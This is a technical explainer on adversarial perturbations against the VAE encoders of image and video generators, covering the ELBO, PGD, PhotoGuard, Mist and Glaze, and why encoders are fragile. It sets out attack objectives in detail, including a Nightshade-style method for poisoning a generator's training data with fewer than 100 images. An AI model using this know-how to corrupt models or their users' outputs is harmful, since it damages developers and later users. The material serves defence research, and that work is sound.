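# Smooth robust latent encoding in variational autoencoders as a defence against adversarial inputs to generative models

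## How a variational autoencoder works, and where generators use one

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks. One compresses an input, such as a photograph, into a much shorter list of numbers, and the other turns that list back into a photograph. Many image and video generators work on these compressed lists because working directly on pixels takes much more computation. Someone with access to the compressing network can change a photograph too slightly for a person to notice but still alter its compressed form enough to disrupt the generator's output. Smooth robust latent encoding is meant to prevent this by retraining the compressing network so that images that look alike have similar compressed forms. However, some artists and photographers deliberately make the same kind of slight changes to their own pictures to stop generators from using them, and a more robust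 network weakens that protection.

### The autoencoder and its objective

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the model and much of its vocabulary. The compressing network is the encoder. For an input x it returns a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), with one entry each for every component of the compressed representation, and together these describe a Gaussian distribution q(z|x) over possible codes. To get a single code z, draw noise η from a standard normal distribution and compute, component by component,

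z = μ(x) + σ(x)·η

This still samples z from a Gaussian, but all the randomness is now in η, so z is an ordinary differentiable function of the encoder's outputs and gradient descent can adjust the encoder through it. An attacker uses the same differentiability to compute gradients all the way back to the pixels. The decoder then maps z to data, and its output for a given x is the reconstruction.

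Ideally, training would maximise log p(x), the log-probability of the real data under the model. For a neural decoder this means integrating over every possible code, which nobody can do exactly. Kingma and Welling maximise a lower bound instead, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

ELBO(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is an average over codes drawn from the encoder's distribution. It is high when the decoder, given such a code, makes the original input probable. With a Gaussian decoder of fixed variance, it amounts to negative squared reconstruction error. The second term is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when the two are equal. It compares the encoder's distribution for this input with the prior p(z), a standard normal that is the same for all inputs. The difference between log p(x) and the ELBO is another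 KL divergence, between q(z|x) and the true distribution of codes given x. Since a KL divergence is never negative, the ELBO is never greater than log p(x).

For Gaussians the KL term has a closed form:

KL = ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²), summed over the components of the code

A component's KL term is zero at μ = 0 and σ = 1. It rises to 4.5 if the mean moves to 3, or to about 4.1 if the standard deviation shrinks to 0.01. The two halves of the ELBO therefore conflict, because accurate reconstruction favours precise codes that lie well apart, while the KL term is smallest when every input has the same vague code. A weight β on the KL term sets the balance, and the standard ELBO has β = 1. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (Camuto, Willetts and colleagues, 2021) describes the β-VAE as raising this weight in the hope that single components of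 the code will line up with single attributes, such as hair colour. Image generators instead use a weight far below 1.

### Diffusion on codes

A diffusion model makes images by removing noise. In training, a network called the denoiser receives a clean example mixed with noise of random strength and learns to predict the noise. Generation starts from pure noise and applies the denoiser repeatedly. Doing this on pixels is slow and takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, put the training of the strongest pixel-based models of the time at 150 to 1,000 GPU-days. They instead train an autoencoder once, then train the diffusion model on its codes. A single pass through the decoder turns a finished code into a picture. The SD-VAE, the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, turns a 256 × 256 colour image into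 a 32 × 32 grid with four channels, which reduces 196,608 numbers to 4,096.

When the finished model generates a picture from a text prompt alone, it doesn't use the encoder. It starts from noise that is already in the space of codes, so the decoder is the only part of the VAE it needs. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), which describes a combined generator and editor, states that without a reference image the system bypasses the VAE encoder but still needs the decoder.

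A generator uses the encoder when it takes in an image, as in editing and training. In editing, the encoder turns the source image into a code that the denoiser can use. One common method adds some noise to this code and then denoises it under a new prompt. The editor in *Paint-Anything* (2026) gives the denoiser the clean code of the source alongside the noisy code of the image being generated. In training, the same VAE encodes the target images. If the encoder gives a training image the wrong code, the denoiser learns to produce that code for the image's caption, and people who never upload an image may see the result.

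Some editors don't rely on the VAE alone to encode the reference image. Boogu-Image also passes the image through a vision transformer, whose output is combined with the text instruction. A perturbation computed against only the VAE leaves that output largely unchanged. In older editors, all information about the source image came through the VAE, so results from them may overstate the damage such a perturbation does in newer ones.

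### The loss of the SD-VAE

The SD-VAE does not train on the plain ELBO. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, whose method starts from this autoencoder, write its loss as a sum to minimise. With the KL weight made explicit it is

L = L_pixel + L_perceptual + L_discriminator + β·KL(q(z|x) ‖ N(0, I))

The pixel term is the L1 or L2 distance between the image and its reconstruction, and on its own it tends to give blurry pictures. The perceptual term, LPIPS, passes both images through a pretrained classification network and compares the network's internal features, which is closer to what a viewer would notice. The discriminator is another network, trained alongside the autoencoder to tell originals from reconstructions patch by patch. The autoencoder's loss falls when the discriminator misclassifies them.

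Rombach and colleagues set β at about 10⁻⁶. They wanted faithful reconstructions and needed the KL term only to keep the codes from growing to an arbitrary scale. The comparison with β = 1 is rough, since the reconstruction terms are not the same, but the effect on σ is easy to work out. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models*, expand the squared reconstruction error for small σ and get

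error ≈ ‖x − D(μ)‖² + σ²·T

where D is the decoder and T measures how strongly its output reacts to a change in the code. The error grows with σ², so training pushes σ towards zero, and only the KL term pushes back. For a single component of the code, setting the derivative of the whole loss to zero gives σ² = β/(β + 2T). With T = 1 that is a standard deviation of about 0.58 at β = 1 and of about 0.0007 at β = 10⁻⁶.

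An SD-VAE code is therefore almost equal to the mean, and Li and colleagues remark that a diffusion model can train on either the code or the mean with almost the same result. They are concerned with the random error that builds up during diffusion sampling and do not consider attackers, but their observation is relevant to attacks too. An autoencoder with σ close to zero behaves almost like a non-variational one, and its decoder gets almost no training on slightly perturbed codes.

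### What current generators use

The VAE is still the usual choice of autoencoder. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) complained in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* that most diffusion transformers, now a common type of denoiser, kept the original VAE encoder while everything around it improved. Newer systems use newer autoencoders with the same basic design. FLUX.2-klein, an image model with about four billion parameters, generates in the code space of a pretrained VAE, according to *ImageTTS* (2026). Microsoft's Mage Team built its own VAE, Mage-VAE, for the generator and editor in *Mage-Flow* (2026). For video, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) say in *Back to Pixels* that frontier models generally work on VAE codes that compress time as well as space. In Wan2.1, an open video model, four frames share one code.

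A robustness result for the SD-VAE does not automatically hold for these successors, and outsiders cannot always tell how they differ from it. *RoAR-VAE* (2026) leaves the FLUX.2 autoencoder out of its baseline comparisons because that model's training data and recipe are undisclosed. Published recipes can also differ greatly from the original. In the *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team dropped both the discriminator and the KL term, so the model has no prior, though it is still called a VAE. The team found that the KL penalty hurt reconstruction and interfered with another loss, which ties the codes to the features of DINOv2, a pretrained vision network.

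Zheng and colleagues replaced the VAE with a representation autoencoder, which uses a frozen vision network as the encoder and trains only the decoder. With DINOv2 as the encoder, it reconstructed ImageNet photographs better than the SD-VAE did, scoring 0.49 against 0.62 on a distance between the statistics of originals and reconstructions (lower is better). *Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Tong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to text-to-image models with denoisers of up to 9.8 billion parameters, using the vision network SigLIP-2. Training converged about four times faster than with the VAE of the earlier FLUX model, though that VAE still reconstructed better, at 0.288 against 0.435. The code of a 224 × 224 image holds roughly twice as many numbers as the image, so the image is not compressed in the ordinary sense. These are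 research models from New York University, and it remains unclear whether any commercial generator has replaced its VAE in this way.

Other researchers are dropping the VAE and generating pixels directly. Song and colleagues fine-tuned Wan2.1 to read and write pixels and got slightly higher benchmark scores than the original. The fine-tuning took little compute because the VAE-based model had already learned what videos look like. *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) found that training image models on pixels from the start converges much more slowly, so its recipe trains on VAE codes first and then on pixels. An attack computed on a VAE has no VAE to target in such a system, but the system still isn't safe, because an attacker can compute gradients through a frozen vision network or a pixel-reading denoiser, both of which are differentiable functions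 of the image.

### Perturbations, budgets and PGD

An adversarial perturbation δ is a change to an input x, chosen so that x + δ still looks like x but the model gets it wrong. Visual similarity is hard to compute, so researchers instead use a norm to measure the size of δ and limit it to a budget ε. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. In a 256 × 256 colour image with values from 0 to 1, the L∞ budget of 8/255 that Lee and colleagues train with lets every value move by eight of the 255 brightness steps. If all of them do, the L2 norm of the change is about 13.9. An L2 budget of 13.9 would also allow an 8 × 8 square to change from black to white, which anyone can see. Budgets in different norms are therefore not comparable, and a robustness figure is hard to interpret unless its norm is given.

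The standard way to find a harmful δ is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Madry and colleagues made the basis of adversarial training. Under an L∞ budget one step is

δₜ₊₁ = Π(δₜ + α·sign(∇L(x + δₜ)))

L is whatever the attacker wants to increase. Against an encoder, it could be the distance between μ(x + δ) and μ(x). The attacker computes the gradient of L with respect to δ and moves each pixel value by the full step α, up or down according to the gradient's sign. The projection Π then clips each entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε, and the loop repeats. Under an L2 budget, the attacker would usually step along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and Π shrinks δ whenever its length exceeds ε. PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. A successful attack shows that the model is vulnerable, but an attack may fail either because the model is robust or because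 the attack used too few steps or a badly chosen L.

Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ; θ) ]

For each training example, the inner maximisation searches for the δ that most harms the current model, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters θ to reduce that harm. With ten PGD steps per example, as in the work of Lee and colleagues, each update needs about eleven gradient computations instead of the one needed in ordinary training. The method comes from classifiers, where it often reduces accuracy on clean inputs somewhat, and Lee and colleagues think it has been neglected in generative models because people fear a similar loss of image quality. A classifier should give x + δ the same label as x, but an autoencoder has no labels, so its designer has to decide what a perturbed image should produce.

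### Who alters the image, and what they know

The person who alters an image is often not the person who submits it to a generative editor. For example, a photographer perturbs a portrait and publishes it, and a stranger downloads it and asks an editor to change the clothes. The photographer controls the pixels until publication, but not the prompt, the random noise or the choice of editor. If the encoder's weights are public, as the SD-VAE's are, the photographer can run PGD on that exact network. If they are private, the photographer can only compute δ on a public encoder and hope that it transfers. In either case, the perturbation is final once the picture is online, while the editor's operator can still replace or harden the encoder. Testing old perturbations on a new encoder is a fair evaluation of this situation, but it gives much less information about robustness to an attacker with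 access to the new encoder.

In a different attack, the attacker places altered images, and perhaps captions, where a developer will collect them for training, and controls only a small part of the training set. The denoiser does not exist yet, so the attacker cannot compute gradients through it. The encoder may well exist already, since developers train an autoencoder once and reuse it for many models, and this makes it the easiest component to target. The attacker has to guess which encoder the developer will pick and whether the developer will filter the data. The attack harms later users, whose own inputs are clean.

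A system may also use the codes for something other than making pictures. Camuto and colleagues mention VAEs that shield downstream tasks from perturbed inputs, and reinforcement-learning agents that perceive their surroundings through a β-VAE's encoder. The attacker could be a user who uploads a file, or someone who can interfere with a camera's signal or the scene in front of it. Keeping the encoder private would hide its gradients from outsiders, but a defender is wise to assume that the weights have leaked to the attacker. Such a system may never run the decoder, and an attack succeeds if it moves the code far enough to change the decision that depends on it, so a reconstruction that looks fine is weak evidence that the system is safe.

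## How an input is built to mislead the encoder

To mislead an encoder, an attacker searches for a perturbation δ to add to an input image x, guided by an objective. *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* (Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak, 2022) sorts the published objectives by the part of the model under attack, how the change in its output is measured, the norm that limits δ, and whether there is a target. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a second image y and tries to make the output for x + δ match the output for y. In an untargeted attack, the attacker makes the output for x + δ as different as possible from the output for x. Researchers developed most of these objectives between 2016 and 2021 on small VAEs trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CelebA (celebrity faces). The tools that protect pictures from Stable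 Diffusion use much the same objectives.

### Matching the code of a target image

The obvious way to make an autoencoder turn one picture into another is to minimise the distance between the reconstruction of x + δ and the target y. Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, tried this and only made the reconstruction blurry. They then attacked the code instead:

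minimise over δ: KL(q(z|x + δ) ‖ q(z|y)) + λ‖δ‖

Here λ controls how strongly the objective penalises larger perturbations, and x + δ has to stay within the valid range of pixel values. The attacker encodes y once, then repeatedly encodes x + δ, computes the objective and uses its gradient to update δ. The model's weights stay fixed. The search doesn't need the decoder, because a decoder given a code close to that of y will return an output close to the reconstruction of y.

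For ordinary autoencoders, Tabacof and colleagues measured the gap between codes with plain L2 distance. For VAEs they report that the KL divergence worked better, and they also thought it better justified, since a VAE's encoder returns a distribution. They give no figures, but the formula for two Gaussians suggests a reason. With μₐ and σₐ for the encoder's outputs on x + δ, and μ_y and σ_y for its outputs on y,

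KL = ½ Σ [ (μₐ − μ_y)²/σ_y² + σₐ²/σ_y² − 1 − log(σₐ²/σ_y²) ]

The KL divergence divides the squared difference in means by σ_y². A component with σ_y = 0.1 holds fairly precise information about y, and missing its mean by 0.5 adds 12.5 to the objective. A component with σ_y = 1 is as noisy as the prior and probably gives the decoder very little information, so the same miss adds only 0.125. Plain distance counts both misses equally, so an attacker who minimises it uses part of the perturbation on components that hardly affect the picture. The KL divergence should lose most of this advantage when σ is about the same in every component, because it is then close to a rescaled squared distance.

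The attacker still has to choose λ. Against a classifier this is easy, since the attacker can look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. A reconstruction only gets gradually closer to the target, so no similar threshold marks success. Tabacof and colleagues rejected a fixed, imperceptible limit on the distortion because the reconstructions were too unlike the target. Instead, they ran the attack with 100 values of λ, from 2⁻²⁰ to 2²⁰, on each of 25 image pairs. Perturbations small enough to fool a classifier left the reconstruction essentially unchanged. Larger ones moved it towards the target almost in proportion to the distortion. Once the code of x + δ practically equalled that of y, further distortion gained nothing.

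Tabacof and colleagues ran the same kind of search on classifiers, where the probability of the wrong class seemed to jump suddenly. Much of that jump comes from the classifier's last step, which turns raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. Suppose a growing δ moves a two-class logit steadily from −4 to 4. The probability rises from 0.02 to 0.98, and nearly half of that rise happens as the logit moves from −1 to 1. When they plotted logits instead of probabilities, the classifiers showed the same linear trade-off as the autoencoders. An autoencoder has no such final step to magnify an attacker's small gain.

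Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, repeated the latent attack on more models: a fully connected VAE, a convolutional VAE and DRAW, a recurrent VAE that builds up its picture over several steps. No attack reproduced the target well without visibly distorting the input. They too describe autoencoders as harder to attack than classifiers, but they tested no classifiers, so the direct evidence is still the 2016 experiment on MNIST and SVHN.

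This does not show that the SD-VAE is hard to attack. The VAEs in both papers were small and trained on the full ELBO, so their codes were much noisier than those of the SD-VAE. Their attackers also tried to make the model return one particular other picture, whereas someone who only wants to spoil an edit can stop much earlier.

### Attacking the reconstruction

The output attack that failed for Tabacof and colleagues worked for Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*. They imagine two people who share a VAE to compress the images they send each other. An attacker shows the sender a picture of a kitten, the sender encodes it, and the receiver's decoder returns a request to pay money into the attacker's account. Only the final picture matters in this scenario, so it makes sense to optimise it directly. Kos and colleagues reuse the VAE's own training loss,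 with ŷ, the reconstruction of the target, in place of the input:

minimise over δ: −E[log p(ŷ|z)] + KL(q(z|x + δ) ‖ p(z)) + λ‖δ‖

The code z comes from the encoder's distribution for x + δ. The KL term from the ELBO here discourages codes far from those used to train the decoder.

Kos and colleagues compared this output attack with a latent attack, mostly on VAE-GANs, which are VAEs trained with a discriminator, as the SD-VAE is. The two attacks did equally well on MNIST. On SVHN, with a zero as the target, about 85 of 100 reconstructions from the latent attack were convincing zeros, against about 5 from the output attack. On CelebA the output attack did better. The output attack was slower because every step has to run the decoder. It took 734 seconds to produce a thousand adversarial images on MNIST, compared with 236 for the latent attack. The latent attack used plain L2 distance between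 mean codes, so an attacker can evidently do well without the KL divergence.

In the latent attack on MNIST, δ had an average L2 norm of 2.96. For a 28 × 28 image, that is a typical change per pixel of about a tenth of the brightness range, or 27 of the 255 steps. But random noise of the same size did not significantly change the reconstructions, so the attack succeeded because of the direction of δ.

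Kos and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the digit from the code, then used an ordinary attack on classifiers to find δ. On MNIST, the attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%, and every prediction was the digit the attacker had chosen. But many of the reconstructions didn't show that digit. The classifier sometimes made confident predictions for codes far from the training data, where the decoder couldn't produce a plausible image. These poor reconstructions hardly matter if the system under attack classifies codes without decoding them.

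In such a system, the attacker may not need the classifier. In *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019) aimed the latent attack at images with a different label, without using the classifier's gradients. On SVHN, the attack reduced the accuracy of a classifier that read a standard VAE's codes from 0.72 to 0.15.

How robust a model looks can depend on whether the tester attacks the latent code or the output. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues tried both attacks. For each image pair, they plotted the distance between reconstruction and target against the size of the perturbation, over 51 values of λ, and used the area under the curve as a score. A score near 100 means the attack made almost no progress toward the target. Averaged over the three datasets, the fully connected VAE scored 25 against the latent attack and 27 against the output attack.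 DRAW with 16 steps and no attention mechanism scored 75 and 26. A tester using only the latent attack would have judged this DRAW model far more robust than the VAE, although the output attack worked about equally well on both. With attention, DRAW scored 95 and 47, so it was harder to attack than the VAE, but by much less than the latent scores alone would suggest.

Camuto and colleagues removed the target from the output attack and called the result maximum damage:

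maximise over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε: ‖D(μ(x + δ) + η·σ(x + δ)) − D(μ(x))‖₂

The first reconstruction comes from a randomly drawn code of the perturbed input, and the second from the mean code of the clean one. Any difference between them counts as damage, whether or not the result looks like a picture of something. To find the source of the damage, the researchers let δ affect only the mean, only the standard deviation, or both, in VAEs trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs). Most of the damage came through the mean. The test allowed large perturbations, with an L2 norm of up to 10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is enough to change every pixel of an MNIST image by about 0.36, which would be easy to see.

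### Moving the code as far as possible

Kos and colleagues also tried an untargeted latent attack, which maximised the distance between the codes of x + δ and x, but it usually failed. They penalised the size of δ without setting a fixed limit, and the distance between codes can keep growing as δ grows, so the search could keep increasing δ instead of settling on a small perturbation. A hard limit on the size of δ prevents this.

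Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021), in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, set such a budget and simplified the objective with a first-order expansion. They start from the squared distance between the two means,

‖μ(x + δ) − μ(x)‖²

For a small δ, the encoder's mean is nearly linear around x:

μ(x + δ) ≈ μ(x) + Jδ

J is the Jacobian, whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of the ith component of the mean with respect to the jth pixel value. Substituting this into the distance cancels μ(x), and the attack becomes

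maximise over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε: ‖Jδ‖²

J depends on x but not on δ, so the attacker computes it once per image. Under an L2 budget, standard linear algebra then gives the answer. For any matrix J there are perpendicular input directions v₁, v₂ and so on, each of length 1, which J stretches by factors s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … and maps to outputs that are again perpendicular. These factors are the singular values of J. Writing δ = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … gives

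‖Jδ‖² = s₁²c₁² + s₂²c₂² + …

The squares of the c's can add up to at most ε², so the sum is largest when the perturbation lies entirely along v₁. The best perturbations are εv₁ and −εv₁, which both move the code by s₁ε.

Kuzina and colleagues noticed that different starting points gave different perturbations, and they computed six for each image. The linear problem has only two best solutions unless the largest singular values are tied, so either those values were close together or some searches stopped before reaching the maximum. Under an L∞ budget, ‖Jδ‖² reaches its maximum at a perturbation that changes every pixel value by exactly ε, up or down. There is no simple formula for the best combination of signs, so attackers use PGD to find a good one.

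The linear approximation gets worse as ε grows, so an attacker with a larger budget should run PGD on the exact distance. PGD must then start from a small random δ, because the distance has its minimum at δ = 0, where its gradient is zero and the search would never leave the original image. In their 2022 paper, Kuzina and colleagues also replaced the distance between means with a symmetric KL divergence between the encoder's distributions for x + δ and x, which accounts for changes in σ.

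None of these untargeted latent attacks involves the decoder, so the attacker may move the code a long way in a direction that barely changes the decoded picture. The maximum damage attack avoids this by including the decoder's Jacobian, J_D. To first order, and ignoring σ, it maximises ‖J_D·J·δ‖, so moving the code increases the objective only if it changes the decoder's output. J_D is irrelevant, though, when the system under attack never runs the decoder.

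### Codes in several layers

Some VAEs have several layers of codes. In NVAE, a deep model of this kind, the top layer comes first, and the distribution of each lower layer depends on the image and the layers above it. An attacker has to choose which layers to match with the target. In their attack on an NVAE trained on CelebA, Kuzina and colleagues found that an effective attack has to leave out the lower layers. Their objective compares only the top few layers, and matching the top two produced reconstructions closer to the target than matching the top eight.

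Attackers who target only the higher latent layers assume that the lower layers hold fine detail, which is of little use to them. Matching the target's face orientation, hairstyle and smile is enough to make the reconstruction look like someone else. Because the perturbation is limited in size, making it match the fine detail as well would leave less of it for changing these features. The order of inference may also help. The lower layers depend on the higher ones, so a change at the top affects the distributions below it even if the attack's objective ignores them.

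Both reasons depend on how the model is built. Willetts and colleagues designed a hierarchical VAE in which inference runs from the bottom layer upwards and the decoder reads every layer directly. They tried attacking the bottom layer alone, the top layer alone and all layers together, and attacking all layers generally worked slightly better. In an older design, the layers form a chain and the decoder reads only the bottom one. Willetts and colleagues guess that their defence failed on such models because an attacker needs to control only that bottom layer. An attacker should therefore check which layers the decoder reads and what each of them holds before choosing which to attack. Stable Diffusion's SD-VAE has a single layer, so there is no choice to make.

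### From small VAEs to image generators

PhotoGuard is a method for protecting photographs from AI editing, which Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) present in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*. Its encoder attack is the targeted latent attack with squared distance instead of the KL divergence:

minimise over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: ‖μ(x + δ) − μ(y)‖²

The target y can be a plain grey image. If the attack succeeds, the protected photograph's code retains little of the photograph, so an editor working from that code produces an edit that looks unrealistic or unrelated to the original. The budget is about 16/255, twice what Lee and colleagues use to train their encoder. The attack involves only the encoder, so the photographer doesn't have to guess the prompt or noise that a stranger will use.

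PhotoGuard also has a diffusion attack, which treats the whole editor as one function from image to image. It minimises the distance between the edited picture and a chosen target picture, so it is an output attack with the denoiser and decoder together in place of the decoder alone. The photographer computes gradients through the decoder, the denoiser and the encoder. The denoiser runs many times in a normal edit, and backpropagating through every step would take too much memory, so PhotoGuard uses only a few steps. The photographer must also supply a prompt, and the stranger will probably type a different one.

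Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, combine an attack on the encoder with one on the denoiser:

maximise over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: w·L_denoise(x + δ) − ‖μ(x + δ) − μ(y)‖

L_denoise is the denoiser's training loss, the error in its noise prediction. A high loss means the denoiser handles the code badly, as if the picture were unlike anything in its training data. The other term pulls the code towards that of a target image. Liang and Wu recommend a high-contrast, repeating pattern as the target, and traces of it then appear in the generated pictures. The weight w balances the two terms. The perturbation budget is 17/255, almost the same as PhotoGuard's. Each step of the attack runs the denoiser only once, at one random noise level, so it takes far less computation than backpropagating through a whole edit. Liang and Wu want one perturbation to work against several uses of a picture, including editing it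 and fine-tuning a model on it.

Glaze (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) is meant to protect artists whose style others copy by fine-tuning a generator on their work. It uses a generator to repaint the artwork x in a clearly different style, such as another painter's, and takes the result as the target y. A grey target would work less well, because the copier would soon notice that training had failed. Glaze then looks for a δ that brings the code of x + δ close to the code of y. Both pictures have the same subject and composition, so their codes differ mostly in style. A person still sees the artist's own style in the protected works, but a model fine-tuned on them learns a style closer to that of y. The attack targets only the encoder, and the denoiser is used only to make y.

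Glaze limits δ by the LPIPS distance between the original and perturbed images, usually with a budget of 0.05. LPIPS is the perceptual measure used in the SD-VAE's training loss. The optimisation penalises only the distance above the budget. An LPIPS budget allows larger changes where a viewer is less likely to notice them, such as in busy brushwork, and it can't be converted exactly into PhotoGuard's limit of 16/255.

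Nightshade, from Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), uses nearly the same optimisation to poison a generator's training data. The attacker picks a concept to damage, such as dogs, and another to replace it, such as cats. Each poisoned example starts as a clearly captioned real photograph of a dog. The target y is a picture of a cat generated from a simple prompt. The attacker alters the photograph to move its code towards the code of y, while keeping the LPIPS distance from the original within 0.07. A denoiser trained on the altered photographs and their original captions learns to produce codes of cats for captions about dogs.

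The optimisation involves only the encoder. The attacker needs few pictures, because even a huge training set has relatively few examples of any single concept. Shan, Ding and colleagues report that fewer than 100 poisoned pictures could corrupt a prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion. A developer who looks through the data will see a picture of a dog with a caption about a dog, and will have no obvious reason to remove it.

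## Why a small change to the input moves the code so far

When Kos and colleagues attacked their MNIST models, random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbation hardly changed the reconstructions. Any explanation of the encoder's vulnerability has to account for this difference between random and adversarial changes, since an encoder that overreacted to every small change would also fail on ordinary noisy photographs. Researchers have proposed three causes: the ELBO constrains the encoder only at the training images, the codes lack noise, and the encoder responds more strongly to changes in some directions than in others. None of these fully explains the vulnerability alone, and much of the evidence comes from toy models and small VAEs.

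### Inputs missing from the training set

Over a whole dataset, the ELBO is a sum. If the input xᵢ occurs nᵢ times, training maximises

Σ nᵢ·ELBO(xᵢ), summed over all possible inputs

An input that never occurs in the training set has nᵢ = 0, so its mean and standard deviation can take any value without changing the sum. *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders* (Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues, 2020) identifies this as a cause of the fragility of VAE codes. A photograph with an adversarial perturbation is almost never in the training set. Even if the original photograph is, the ELBO doesn't require the two codes to be close.

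Cemgil and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a toy VAE whose input and code can each take only a limited number of values, arranged in a circle. The encoder has a separate centre and spread for every input value, so it can represent practically any mapping. They trained the model by maximising the ELBO on a random sample that left out some input values. The model fitted the data fairly well, and its decoder gave similar outputs for neighbouring codes, but its encoder often gave very different codes to neighbouring inputs. The encoder's settings for the missing values depended entirely on the random initialisation.

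A neural network uses the same weights for every image, so training on some images also teaches it something about images it has never seen. VAEs usually reconstruct test photographs well, although these are not in the training set. The toy model therefore shows what the ELBO permits, which may be worse than what a real encoder does. It also doesn't explain why random noise should do less harm than a computed perturbation of the same size, since both produce unseen inputs.

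The same researchers also trained linear classifiers on a real VAE's mean codes to recognise 17 attributes in CelebA photographs, such as baldness or eyeglasses. Accuracy on clean images ranged from 71.4% to 97.8%, and a PGD attack with a radius of 0.1 reduced it to zero for all 17. When Cemgil and colleagues added a training term that keeps the codes of perturbed images near those of the originals, accuracy under attack rose above 80% for two attributes but stayed at about 1% for three others. The improvement suggests that the lack of this constraint was part of the problem. In a test on coloured digits, choosing the perturbed images at random helped much less than choosing them with an attack, so the directions in which training constrains the encoder also matter.

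### Codes with almost no noise

The noise in the codes encourages training to place similar images close together. Suppose a code has one component and the training images are encoded 0.01 apart. With σ = 0.1, a code drawn for one image could easily have come from any of several dozen neighbours. The decoder's best output is then roughly the average of those images, which is accurate only if they look alike. With σ = 0.0007, the value worked out earlier for a KL weight of 10⁻⁶, the nearest neighbour is 14 standard deviations away, so the decoder can always identify the right image. With flexible enough networks, the images could then be encoded in any order without increasing the reconstruction error.

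Willetts and colleagues call this lookup-table behaviour. A small change in the code may lead to an entirely different picture, and nothing makes the encoder give similar images similar codes. The aggregate posterior, which is the average of the encoder's distributions over all training images, shows which codes the decoder has been trained on. If each distribution is a narrow spike, most of the space between the spikes is empty. An attacker can move a code into one of these gaps, where the decoder's output is unpredictable, or onto the code of an unrelated image.

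Willetts and colleagues describe this as a limiting case with almost no noise and very powerful networks. The SD-VAE has almost no noise, but it can hardly be a pure lookup table. Diffusion models learn to generate its codes, which would be very difficult if neighbouring codes represented unrelated images. The SD-VAE's convolutional layers also apply the same filters everywhere in an image, which limits how arbitrary the codes can be.

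Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, work out when the noise disappears. Their decoder returns a Gaussian with mean D(z) and variance 1/γ², so a large γ means that training penalises reconstruction errors heavily. As γ grows, the best encoder's variance shrinks in proportion to 1/γ², and its mean approaches the exact inverse of the decoder. With a standard normal prior, their formula for component k of the code is

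σₖ² ≈ 1/(1 + γ²‖dₖ‖²)

where dₖ is the kth column of the decoder's Jacobian, which measures how strongly the picture reacts to that component. If ‖dₖ‖ = 1, the standard deviation is about 0.30 at γ² = 10 and 0.003 at γ² = 100,000. A weight β on the KL term replaces γ² with γ²/β, so lowering β reduces the noise just as raising γ does. Setting γ² = 2 gives the expression that Li and colleagues' expansion led to for the SD-VAE. Only a component that the decoder ignores keeps the prior's standard deviation of 1.

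Reizinger and colleagues checked the prediction on small three-layer networks with 60,000 synthetic samples, using 20 random seeds for each of five values of γ² from 10 to 100,000. The variance fell at the predicted rate. They caution that it may be unclear in practice when γ² is large enough for the theory to apply.

The proof also assumes that the code has as many components as the input and that the decoder is invertible. In that case, an encoder that inverts the decoder would reconstruct x + δ exactly, so a small perturbation would change the reconstruction only slightly. A lack of noise is therefore not enough to make reconstructions fragile. But image autoencoders compress their input, so the decoder cannot produce most perturbed images. No code corresponds exactly to such an image, and the ELBO again does not determine which code the encoder gives it.

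Camuto and colleagues tested the role of noise by adding a constant of 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 to σ in VAEs trained on MNIST. The more noise they added, the more probable the original image remained under the maximum damage attack. Because the noise was present during training, the encoder's mean may have adapted to it, so some of the protection could come from a change in the mean. Comparing values of β has the same problem, because raising β in their β-VAEs both increased the encoder's variance and shrank its Jacobian.

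### A linear encoder

The third explanation, the encoder's uneven response to different directions, also explains why random noise has little effect. Suppose an encoder for 28 × 28 images, which have 784 pixel values, has mean μ(x) = Wx and a σ of 0.1 in every component for every input. The largest singular value of W is 4, and its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared singular values, is 6. The attacker has an L2 budget of 0.5, which amounts to a typical change per pixel of less than five of the 255 brightness steps.

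The best perturbation lies along the direction that W stretches most and moves the code by 4 × 0.5 = 2. Since σ stays the same, the KL divergence between the new code distribution and the old one is half the squared distance divided by σ²:

KL = ½ × (2/0.1)² = 200

A perturbation of the same length in a random direction has, on average, 1/784 of its squared length along each of 784 perpendicular directions. The average squared movement of the code is therefore

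0.5² × 6²/784 ≈ 0.0115

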